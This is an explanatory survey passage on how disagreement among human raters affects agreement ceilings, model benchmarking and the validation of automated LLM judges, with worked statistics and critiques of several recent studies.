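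Later research suggests that group membership explains only a little of the variation between individuals. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight safety datasets, including the larger DICES set and PRISM. They estimated that accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variance in raters' overall strictness by an average of 5.25 per cent. Accounting for cultural zone, a grouping of countries by the values their people report in surveys, reduced it by 5.08 per cent. *Who and What?* (2026) found that label variation may depend more on how individuals respond to particular items than on rater characteristics or items alone.

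An average can hide large differences on particular topics. A group that is stricter than others about religion but more relaxed about profanity might appear typical overall. Saakyan and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of items in most of the datasets were ones that a majority in one broad cultural group would probably consider unsafe while the other groups considered them safe. One was a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take "to wise up". None of the eight raters from more secular countries labelled it harmful, but all five from more traditional ones did.

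The 10 per cent figure is sensitive to small numbers of raters. An item could qualify with two "unsafe" votes out of three in one group if the other groups clearly considered it safe. When Saakyan and colleagues required stronger evidence, the share fell to about 3 per cent.

Raters from different demographic groups can disagree even about content that isn't about their own group. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm scores than men on average, and non-White raters' scores also differed from White raters'. The racial difference was nearly the same after the researchers excluded images that depicted race or nationality. The groups may differ more broadly in what they consider harmful, or in how they use the scale, and comparing group averages can't distinguish the two.

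## Does human disagreement cap the score a model can reach?

Disagreement between raters limits how well a model can score against their labels, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which the raters agree with each other. This limit, called the agreement ceiling, is the highest score any predictor could reach against a given set of labels. If two experts pick the same answer 71 per cent of the time, the ceiling might be anywhere from 71 to 92 per cent. Many researchers treat the agreement rate as the ceiling, so they would conclude that a model that matches these experts 66 per cent of the time has almost finished the task.

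### The argument for a ceiling

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the argument about preference labels in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. The two reports in each pair answered the same query, and three experts from a pool of 16 independently chose the better one. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.428.

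Lv and colleagues then trained a model to write a separate rubric for each query. A rubric passed if an automated judge using it gave the higher score to the report that most of the experts preferred. The best version's rubrics passed on 65.68 per cent of the test pairs. GPT-5 picked the preferred report in 59.93 per cent of pairs when simply asked which was better, and a general rubric written by people did no better than chance. Lv and colleagues call 71.4 per cent a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that the remaining errors come mostly from ambiguous pairs and not from the model's limitations.

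Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The experts' labels are the only standard for the model's choices.
2. Two experts choose the same report 71.4 per cent of the time.
3. No predictor can match an expert more often than another expert does.
4. So no predictor can score above 71.4 per cent.

Step 1 is reasonable for preferences, and step 2 is a measurement. Step 3 is mistaken, though it sounds plausible, because a machine could agree with people more than they agree with each other. Both experts sometimes misread things and have unusual tastes, so either may be the odd one out when they disagree. A predictor without such quirks would avoid about half of those disagreements.

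### Predicting the popular answer

Suppose a share *p* of all raters would prefer report A and the rest would prefer report B. Two raters picked at random both choose A with probability *p*², and both choose B with probability (1 − *p*)², so

agreement between two raters = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A predictor that always gives the more common report matches a randomly chosen rater with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, and no other fixed answer can do better.

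| Share preferring the more popular report | Two raters agree | Best predictor matches one rater | Best predictor matches a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If *q* is the larger share, the predictor's advantage over a second rater is

*q* − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² = (1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1)

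Neither factor can be negative, so the best predictor never does worse than the second rater. They score the same only when all raters prefer the same report or are evenly split. The predictor's advantage is greatest, at 12.5 percentage points, when three quarters of raters prefer the same report.

The result also holds for more than two options. The probability that two raters agree is the sum of the squared shares, which can't exceed the largest share. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) accordingly takes one minus the largest share as the lowest error rate any model could achieve on an item.

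Step 3 is therefore false in general, but it is true of a model that imitates raters by choosing answers at random in the same proportions as they do. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A, such a model chooses A 75 per cent of the time and matches a rater only 62.5 per cent of the time, as a second rater would. A model that always chose A would match a rater 75 per cent of the time, but a model can do this only if it can predict which answer is popular.

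The calculation also assumes that the predictor makes the same prediction for every rater. Suppose half of raters firmly prefer short answers and the other half long ones. A single prediction can match only 50 per cent of them, but a model given each rater's preference could match nearly all. So when raters disagree because of stable differences in taste, a personalised model can reach a higher score.

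### How high could the ceiling be?

The average agreement of 71.4 per cent doesn't show how the disagreement is distributed across pairs. At one extreme, the experts might be unanimous about 42.8 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the other 57.2 per cent. They would then agree on all the unanimous pairs and half of the split pairs, or 71.4 per cent overall. The best predictor would also match an expert on all the unanimous pairs and half of the split pairs, so its ceiling would be 71.4 per cent, as Lv and colleagues say.

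At the other extreme, 82.7 per cent of experts might favour the same report in every single pair. Two experts would still agree 71.4 per cent of the time (0.827² + 0.173²), but a predictor that always named the favourite would match an expert 82.7 per cent of the time. No other distribution with the same average agreement gives a higher ceiling. The general formula is

highest possible ceiling against one rater = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement − 1)

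When the two options are equally common, the quantity under the square root is kappa. The highest kappa a predictor can reach with a rater therefore lies between the raters' own kappa and its square root, which here are 0.43 and 0.65.

Lv and colleagues, however, scored their model against the majority choice of three experts rather than the choice of one, which raises the upper end of the range. If 82.7 per cent of experts favour a report, the majority of three randomly chosen experts will favour it 92 per cent of the time (0.827³ + 3 × 0.827² × 0.173). If experts are evenly split on a pair, the majority of three is still equally likely to favour either report. The ceiling for the score they report is therefore between 71.4 and about 92 per cent.

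Their model's score of 65.68 per cent is about 6 points below the lower figure and 26 points below the higher one. It has achieved 73 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing if the lower figure is the true ceiling, but 37 per cent if the higher one is. The conclusion that the remaining errors mostly come from ambiguous pairs depends on the true ceiling being near the lower figure.

The human score in this comparison should also be measured against a majority. A fourth expert would match the majority of the original three between 71.4 and 77.5 per cent of the time, depending on the same unknown distribution. The original three would match it more often, about 86 per cent of the time on average, but only because their own votes help decide it.

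Agreement also varies by topic. The ceilings below are based on the assumptions that the figures Lv and colleagues report for each topic are Fleiss's kappas, and that neither report in a pair was more likely to win.

| Topic | Kappa | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling, against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% | 94% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% | 94% |
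| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% | 90% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% | 89% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% | 92% |

Lv and colleagues describe law and science as more verifiable and the arts as inherently subjective. That may explain why experts agreed less about the arts, but it doesn't mean a model must score lower on them. The ranges overlap so much that the true ceiling could be higher for the arts than for law.

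The choice of pairs also lowered agreement. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, because an obviously weak report would have taught the model little about fine differences. The 71.4 per cent figure therefore applies to these experts and these pairs, and isn't a general limit on how well people can judge research reports.

### Why three raters aren't enough

Three labels per pair can't show where in the range the ceiling lies. With two options and three raters, the vote is either 3–0 or 2–1, and it doesn't matter which report wins because the choice of which one appears as A is arbitrary. If each rater prefers A with probability *p*, the chance of a unanimous vote is 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that two raters agree is 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). Across pairs, both rates depend only on the average of *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of unanimous votes gives no information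 beyond the agreement rate.

A fourth rater makes 2–2 splits possible, and they are much more common if disagreement is concentrated in coin-toss pairs. The table shows the expected votes at each extreme when raw agreement is 71.4 per cent.

| Vote | All disagreement in coin-toss pairs | Disagreement spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, 3–0 | 57% | 57% |
| Three raters, 2–1 | 43% | 43% |
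| Four raters, 4–0 | 50% | 47% |
| Four raters, 3–1 | 29% | 41% |
| Four raters, 2–2 | 21% | 12% |

Lv and colleagues report unanimous votes on 57.8 per cent of pairs, which fits both columns about equally well. A fourth label on a few hundred of their pairs would probably distinguish the two extremes. It wouldn't determine the ceiling exactly, because many distributions between the extremes produce similar numbers of 2–2 splits, but each further rater would narrow the range.

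Inoshita shows how uncertain a ceiling can be when most items have only about three labels. The study applied several statistical methods for estimating the underlying shares of opinion to GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 raters each. With seven categories of emotion, the lowest possible error rate was 25.8 per cent by one method and 39.1 per cent by another. The classifier under evaluation had an error rate of 38.8 per cent, so it had considerable room to improve by the first estimate but had already reached the limit by the second.

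Inoshita also tried to separate careless labels from real ambiguity. Estimates of the share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38 to 103 per cent, depending on the method and on whether it included this adjustment. A share above 100 per cent is impossible, which is a sign that the method overestimated the unavoidable error. Inoshita commits only to a cautious minimum of about 33 per cent, which is still substantial but leaves open how much the classifier could improve.

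### Simulated raters and real systems

Researchers had challenged the ceiling argument well before Lv and colleagues used it. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for its origin. With the help of a professional search service, they found six papers, some by prominent researchers, that stated the assumption outright, but none that cited a source for it. They also found 20 language-processing systems, described in six papers, that had scored higher than the raters' agreement. Those systems had a median score of 0.836, compared with a median agreement of 0.75 on the same tasks.

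Some of these counterexamples may be weaker than they look. Most of the papers measured a system's performance by its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Rater agreement is often reported as kappa, which, unlike F1, corrects for chance agreement. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the two can still be compared because chance agreement is close to zero when the task is to mark phrases in a text. This argument is less convincing for tasks with a few fixed labels, such as deciding whether a witness is lying. Boguslav and Cohen were also looking for systems that beat rater agreement, so the 20 they found don't show how often it happens.

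A simulation avoids these problems because the researchers control how the raters behave. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two raters who labelled items "yes" or "no". Each item had a number, and the raters chose at random, with a higher number making "yes" more likely. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on those labels and tested it on 100 new items that both raters had labelled. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

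The raters' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with the raters was 0.35. The labels were balanced, so the ceiling on the model's kappa should lie between 0.16 and its square root, 0.40, and the model's 0.35 falls within that range. The model agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other because it answered "yes" whenever "yes" was more likely, and the raters often didn't.

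Richie and colleagues point out that, because both artificial raters followed the same rule, they could equally be one person labelling everything twice. So neither a rater's agreement with other people nor their consistency with themselves caps the score a model can reach. If a rater repeats their own label only 68 per cent of the time, a model might still predict that rater's next label more often than that.

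In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the two raters different thresholds for "yes", and the model's score still exceeded the raters' agreement with each other under a wide range of conditions. The model could fall short when it lacked information that the raters were using. Real models often lack such information, which may be why the ceiling argument seemed right for so long. A model that can't recognize what makes a research report useful will score below the experts' agreement, regardless of where the ceiling is.

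Agreement between raters still helps predict how well a model is likely to do. In the simulations, runs with higher agreement tended to have higher model scores (a correlation of 0.48), and Boguslav and Cohen found the same tendency among real systems. But treating agreement as a strict limit can be expensive. Richie and colleagues describe a team that paid for a new dataset because it believed models had reached the human ceiling on existing tests of word similarity. If the ceiling was higher than the team thought, the old tests could still have distinguished better models from worse ones.

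Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, used an automated judge to score how well AI-generated images matched a description, on a scale from 0 to 2. Four people also labelled 168 of the images. The judge's weighted kappa with their majority label was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of the people.

That comparison favours the judge, because a majority of four is steadier than one person. The judge's kappa with individual raters was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average kappa between two raters was 0.53. A fairer test is to compare each person and the judge with an average of the human scores. Each person's scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the mean of the other three, and the judge's correlated at 0.70 with the mean of all four. The extra person in that mean probably accounts for only about 0.02 of the judge's lead. However, Xu and colleagues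 chose the images so that the judge's scores would be evenly spread, which may have raised its correlation. In their study, the judge agreed with people at least as well as another person would, and possibly a little better.

A system can also beat human agreement easily, without being able to judge what it is scoring. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 1,200 figures from computer science papers. Two raters' overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were within one point of each other 71.5 per cent of the time, while the best automated system came within one point of the raters' mean 93.4 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues rightly say that these two percentages measure different things. Most of the figures were good, so giving every one the average score of 8.13 would have come within one point of the raters' mean 87.9 per cent of the time.

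### Correcting for raters' errors

Some researchers try to estimate the ceiling from the agreement rate by assuming a particular pattern of errors. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this for travel plans. They recruited 203 travel experts and had three of them compare each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries. The experts could choose either plan or reject both, and two experts agreed 71.69 per cent of the time. Qu and colleagues' scoring system, which combines fixed rules with a language model's ratings, matched the experts' majority choice 60.29 per cent of the time.

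They assumed that each comparison has one right answer, that every expert finds it with the same probability *r*, and that wrong answers are spread equally over the other two options. Agreement between two experts would then be

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² ÷ 2

Setting this equal to 0.7169 gives an *r* of about 83.9 per cent, which Qu and colleagues call the human reliability ceiling. Using the same method, they estimated that their system finds the right answer 68.9 per cent of the time, or 82.1 per cent as often as an expert.

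Qu and colleagues' experts agreed at almost exactly the same rate as the experts who compared research reports, yet one team put the ceiling at 83.9 per cent and the other at 71.4. The difference comes mainly from their assumptions. Spreading the errors evenly puts the ceiling at the top of its possible range, while equating it with raw agreement puts it at the bottom. (With only two options, Qu and colleagues' method would give 82.7 per cent for the research reports.)

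To check their assumptions, Qu and colleagues calculated that all three experts should agree 59.4 per cent of the time, and the actual figure was 59.0. This is weaker support than it seems, because other patterns fit just as well. Suppose 48 per cent of comparisons are clear, 39 per cent are coin tosses between the two plans, and the other 13 per cent are evenly split between all three options. Pairs of experts would then agree about 71.8 per cent of the time and all three would agree 59.2 per cent of the time, but the ceiling for a model scored against one expert would be only 71.8 per cent.

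Qu and colleagues also misapply the correction. Their formula is for a system scored against one expert at a time, but they scored theirs against majority labels and left out pairs with no clear winner. Under their own assumptions, when one plan really is better and the majority picks a plan, it picks the better one about 98 per cent of the time. With labels that accurate, the system's score needs very little correction. Its estimated accuracy would be about 61 per cent instead of 68.9, and the gap between it and the ceiling would be much larger than they suggest.

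Qu and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 53.4 to 66.7 per cent for the 60.29 per cent figure, so sampling error matters at least as much here as noise in the labels.

### The limit on correlations

When raters score answers on a scale, researchers usually measure a model by the correlation between its scores and theirs. This also has a ceiling above the level of human agreement. Suppose each rating is the sum of a view that all raters share and a random error of the rater's own. The standard result from test theory is then

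observed correlation = correlation with the shared view × √reliability

Reliability here means the correlation the ratings would have with a second set collected in the same way. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.40, a model that perfectly predicted their shared view would correlate at √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with either rater. The model's correlation is higher because only one rater's random errors reduce it, while both raters' errors reduce the correlation between them.

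Averaging several raters' scores raises the ceiling further, because it raises reliability. The earlier formula for the reliability of an average, which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula, gives these results when one rater's reliability is 0.40:

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Another rater's correlation with it | Highest possible correlation for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
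| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with the average of ten raters. The model predicts that average slightly better than another rater would, but its correlation is well below the ceiling of 0.93. If the model's developers compared its 0.60 with the correlation of 0.40 between two individual raters, they might wrongly conclude that it was far better than a person. By the same formula, researchers would need 14 raters for each item to raise the reliability of the average to 0.90.

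These figures depend on the raters' errors being independent. If the raters all give extra credit for length, the formula treats that preference as part of their shared view. A model could then approach the ceiling by rewarding length too. The ceiling limits how well a model can predict the raters but doesn't show how well it could judge quality.

### Comparing models with noisy labels

Disagreement between raters makes differences between models look smaller than they are. Suppose model A really gives the better answer in 60 per cent of comparisons with model B, and raters correctly identify the better answer 82.7 per cent of the time. A will win when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

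observed win rate = 0.60 × 0.827 + 0.40 × 0.173 = 0.565

A's lead over an even result has fallen from 10 points to 6.5. Errors of this kind multiply the lead by 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the raters' accuracy, so an accuracy of 82.7 per cent gives a multiplier of 0.654.

A large enough sample will still show that the better model is ahead. Researchers would need about 195 comparisons with perfect labels, or about 455 with these, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting A's advantage at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 2,000 comparisons, the margin of error on the 56.5 per cent would be about two points. So a benchmark can rank models reliably even when its individual labels are quite unreliable. For the same reason, a model that has reached the level of human agreement on a large benchmark can still be clearly worse than the next model.

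More comparisons help only if the raters' errors don't favour one of the models. Suppose B writes longer answers and raters tend to choose the longer one. Their errors will then mostly favour B. This could put B ahead of a better model, and collecting more labels would make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

Correcting the observed 56.5 per cent back to 60 is also not always right. The correction assumes that each comparison has a better answer that raters sometimes miss. If the raters disagree because they want different things, there may be no such answer, and 56.5 per cent is how often people prefer model A.

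### An estimated human score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. The others were not clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77 per cent, but they do not claim that this is a ceiling for models.

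Baig and colleagues couldn't measure the human score directly because many pairs combined proposals written for different prompts, and often no other researcher had rated both. Instead, they simulated a second opinion. Ten researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs, and revised their scores. Each benchmark label came from one researcher. For each proposal in a pair, Baig and colleagues randomly drew a score from one of the two people who had rated it but hadn't discussed it with that researcher. They checked whether the higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark label. After excluding ties, they had results for 85 pairs.

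With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 77 per cent is at least nine points in either direction. It is probably wider, since some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also underestimate human agreement, because the two scores can come from different people. If one marks more harshly, the better proposal may get the lower score.

Even if the 77 per cent agreement figure is accurate, a model could score higher. If the benchmark labels and the second opinions were equally reliable, the ceiling would be between 77 and 87 per cent. But the benchmark labels were probably more reliable, because Baig and colleagues used only labels from researchers who were strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart, and didn't apply these conditions to the second opinions. If the benchmark labels matched the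 prevailing view among researchers 95 per cent of the time and the second opinions matched it 80 per cent of the time, the two would agree 77 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicted the prevailing view would score 95 per cent.

The human score also depends heavily on which labels the benchmark includes. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other's first preferences between proposals for the same prompt only 53 per cent of the time when preferences of any confidence level were counted. By the ceiling argument, a model would have had almost nothing to learn from these researchers. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, which suggests some of the earlier disagreement was noise.

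Some of that noise may have come from haste. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score about 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often, which would have raised the estimated human score.

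## When an automated judge agrees with people as often as people do

Raters disagree with each other, so no automated judge can agree with all of them. Researchers therefore often apply a parity test, which a judge passes if it agrees with raters as often as raters agree with each other. Gemini, for example, narrowly passed when its empathy ratings were compared with those of Kumar and colleagues' experts.

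The parity test depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail: researchers measured both agreement figures in the same way, the human figure is worth matching, each item has one label to agree on, and a judge's errors do no more damage than a person's.

### Comparing like with like

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label a new set of 100 answers as harmful or harmless, and a judge labels the same answers.

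| Raters' labels | Answers | Judge gives the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 70 | 61 |
| Ana alone dissents | 14 | 12 |
| Ben alone dissents | 10 | 8 |
| Cleo alone dissents | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

Two raters agree on the 70 unanimous answers and, on average, a third of the other 30, which makes 80. The judge agrees with Ana on 74 answers, with Ben on 78 and with Cleo on 84, an average of just under 79, so by this measure it does slightly worse than a person. It seems to do better than a person if it is compared with the majority instead, which it matches on 84 answers.

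The 84 is higher because a majority is easier to match than a single rater. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that people disagree with the majority too, so a judge's score against it means little without a person's score for comparison.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. They leave out one rater at a time and check whether the judge or that rater better matches the raters who remain. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it works like this:

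1. Leave out Ana. For each answer, count how many of the other two gave the judge's label and how many gave Ana's. The higher count wins, and equal counts are a tie.
2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana did at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat for Ben and Cleo, and correct for having run three tests.
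5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

With Ana left out, the judge wins on the 12 answers where it agreed with Ben and Cleo and Ana didn't. Ana wins on the 9 where all three raters agreed and the judge didn't. The other 79 are ties, because either the judge and Ana gave the same label or Ben and Cleo disagreed. The judge therefore did at least as well as Ana on 91 answers, and Ana did at least as well as the judge on 88.

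The test statistic is

*t* = (rater's lead − ε) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

where *n* is the number of answers and *s* is the standard deviation of the results, counting 1 for a rater's win, −1 for a judge's win and 0 for a tie. With ε at 0.10, Ana's *t* is (−0.03 − 0.10) ÷ (0.46 ÷ 10) = −2.83. A large negative value is evidence that the judge trails her by less than the allowance, if it trails her at all.

| Rater left out | Judge at least as good | Rater at least as good | Rater's lead | p-value | Threshold |
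|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 91% | 88% | −3 points | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Ben | 91% | 92% | 1 point | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Cleo | 91% | 97% | 6 points | 0.12 | 0.027 |

The thresholds come from the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits false positives across several related tests. The judge beats Ana and Ben but not Cleo, so it passes with two of the three raters.

The result here depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With ε at zero, the judge would beat nobody, and with ε at 0.2 it would beat all three. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more and whose labels are more reliable. These values may suit a budget, but they let a judge fall further behind an expert than behind a crowdworker. In their experiments, hardly any model passed with ε below 0.05 and almost all passed with ε above 0.3. A judge that passes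 may therefore still be worse than a rater, though not by much given the savings.

The test can fail a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, and it can pass one that agrees less often. Experts comparing chatbot conversations in MT-Bench agreed 66 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o matched their majority 68 per cent of the time, but it didn't beat any of the three experts, even with ε at 0.2. With only 120 items and about two labels for each, this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than an expert. On a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, GPT-4o matched the majority 63 per cent of the time, below the experts' 69 per cent agreement, but beat three of the four experts. On the same dataset, all six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine questions, which often needed more emotional intelligence or understanding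 of context.

Skewed labels can distort this test too. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, experts gave 89 per cent of summaries the top score for consistency. A judge that gave every summary the top score would tie on most items and pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest giving more weight to items whose majority label is rare.

### Passing when raters barely agree

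The alternative annotator test requires each rater to label many items, preferably at least 30. AltRA-Test drops that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the resulting increase in disagreement (one minus alpha) is clearly less than 10 per cent.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, using each model only on the kinds of material it could handle. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. That rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompting method, though choosing the best of several attempts also makes a pass by chance more likely.

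One of the datasets, of small photographs, had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test works well when there is a right answer, but this result can't show how well it works for qualities such as warmth.

A random judge can also pass if the raters hardly agree. When a random label replaces one of the three human labels, only one of the three pairs of labels still comes from two people, so alpha falls to about a third. The loss, two thirds of alpha, is smaller than the allowance, a tenth of one minus alpha, whenever the raters' alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations, random judges started to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences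 between generated outputs were below that level, including one for synthetic speech with an alpha of 0.01.

A minimum of 0.2 rules out random judges but not bad rubrics. If an unclear criterion leaves alpha at 0.3, a judge may pass by matching people who each interpreted the criterion differently. Calderon and colleagues also warn against deliberately choosing weak raters to make a judge look good, and ask researchers to report agreement between the raters and describe who they were.

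### Whose views the judge matches

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge can get a perfect score on their test by giving the majority label every time. That is desirable if the dissenters made mistakes. But if a minority of raters consistently find some kinds of answer offensive, such a judge will always label those answers inoffensive.

Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in the 350 DICES conversations. Four judges passed when the test drew labels from all the raters. The researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only one judge, Gemma-3-12B, passed in every group. The other three, Gemini-3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters.

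They conclude that the pooled test had hidden a misalignment with this group. That is plausible, but failing the test only means that there wasn't enough evidence that a judge was good enough. Even a judge with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of the 13 tests would pass them all only about half the time, if the results were independent. Three failures in the same group are less likely to be chance, but all three judges were compared with the same Latinx raters, so one unusual sample could explain them all. More raters from that group would help to settle it.

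### Items with more than one defensible label

People and a judge can choose different labels even if they see an answer the same way. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which one rater could defend several labels because the instructions are vague or context is missing. For instance, a rater might think it reasonable to call the short headache answer either harmful, because it omits the warning signs, or harmless, because its advice is sound.

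In most labelling tasks, raters must choose one label. They could instead mark every label they find acceptable, and Guerdan and colleagues call this set of labels a response set. Suppose many people label the headache answer, and two automated judges each label it many times.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "harmful" | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Accept only "harmless" | 40% | 40% | 55% |
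| Accept either | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "harmful" when forced | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Accept "harmful" at all | 60% | 60% | 45% |

When forced to choose, people who accept either label split evenly, while Judge A always picks "harmful". Judge B therefore matches people's forced choices exactly, and Judge A gives the opposite majority label. But suppose a company wants to block any answer that at least half of people could accept calling harmful. Judge A would block this answer and Judge B would let it through, so the company would pick the wrong judge if it relied on forced-choice labels.

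More forced-choice labels wouldn't help, because a split of 45 to 55 could come from people with firm views or from many different mixtures of firm and undecided people. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task has a separate option for every case, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

They compared four approaches to measuring agreement on 11 tasks, which covered qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity.

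| Raters give | Researchers compare | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| One label | The most common label | Raw agreement, kappa, alpha |
| One label | The share choosing each label | KL divergence, JS divergence |
| All acceptable labels | The list of accepted labels | Coverage |
| All acceptable labels | The share accepting each label | Mean squared error |

The two divergences measure how far apart two distributions of labels are. For each measure, Guerdan and colleagues picked the judge with the best score and checked how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated how common a quality was. In the published version, which covers nine commercial models, they report that judges chosen by the standard forced-choice approach performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen using response sets.

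In an earlier version with eight models, the measures chose different judges for toxicity and for the fluency of summaries, but the same judge on other tasks. For toxicity, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but second worst by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best by forced choice but was 30 per cent less consistent with people's decisions. For fluency, one version of KL divergence favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over the judge with the least bias. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

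Mean squared error on response sets was the best measure for choosing judges, averaged over all the tasks. Kappa and similar measures did worse even when few people would have accepted a second label. KL divergence from the human labels to the judge's did nearly as well as mean squared error on response sets, as long as fewer than about 20 to 30 per cent of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

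However, Guerdan and colleagues didn't have response sets from people. They took existing forced-choice labels and assumed various rates at which people would also have accepted the other label, using the range they had observed in the judges. For fluency, three judges' rates ran from 10 to 53 per cent, but human rates may vary less. They also defined success at both jobs by response sets, which favoured measures based on them. The study therefore shows how badly forced choice could mislead researchers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

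Finding out may not take much extra labelling. In the experiments, about 100 items labelled with both forced choices and response sets were enough to correct the forced-choice labels on the rest almost completely. Response sets may take raters more effort, though, and a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option is simpler where it fits.

### Shared error

Automated judges are cheap and fast, and they don't get tired halfway through a batch. They can also be better than the people they would replace. Gemini, for example, matched the empathy experts much more closely than crowdworkers did. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test for this situation, which compares how well a judge and non-experts each match a single expert. A pass would justify replacing those non-experts with the judge, but not replacing the expert.

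Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that automated judges can give the same output different scores on repeated runs. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time.

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are harmful. An automated judge flags all of them, but it also flags another 6 per cent of answers just because they mention a drug dose, so its estimate will be about 26 per cent. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about nine points, so the true figure is well within range. With 10,000 answers, the margin is less than one point, but the estimate is still about six points too high. If 20 people had shared the work, some might have been too strict about doses and others too lenient, and their errors would have partly cancelled out.

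A constant error matters less when researchers only want to rank models. If every model mentions doses equally often, the judge will overstate harm for all of them by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. This fits the finding of *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* that a judge's scores broadly followed people's ratings of five models but diverged from them on individual responses. The study recommends using judges to screen out weak models but not to replace human raters. But people rated only 12 responses from each model, so even the ranking is uncertain. If one model mentions doses more often than the rest, the judge will also rank it too low.

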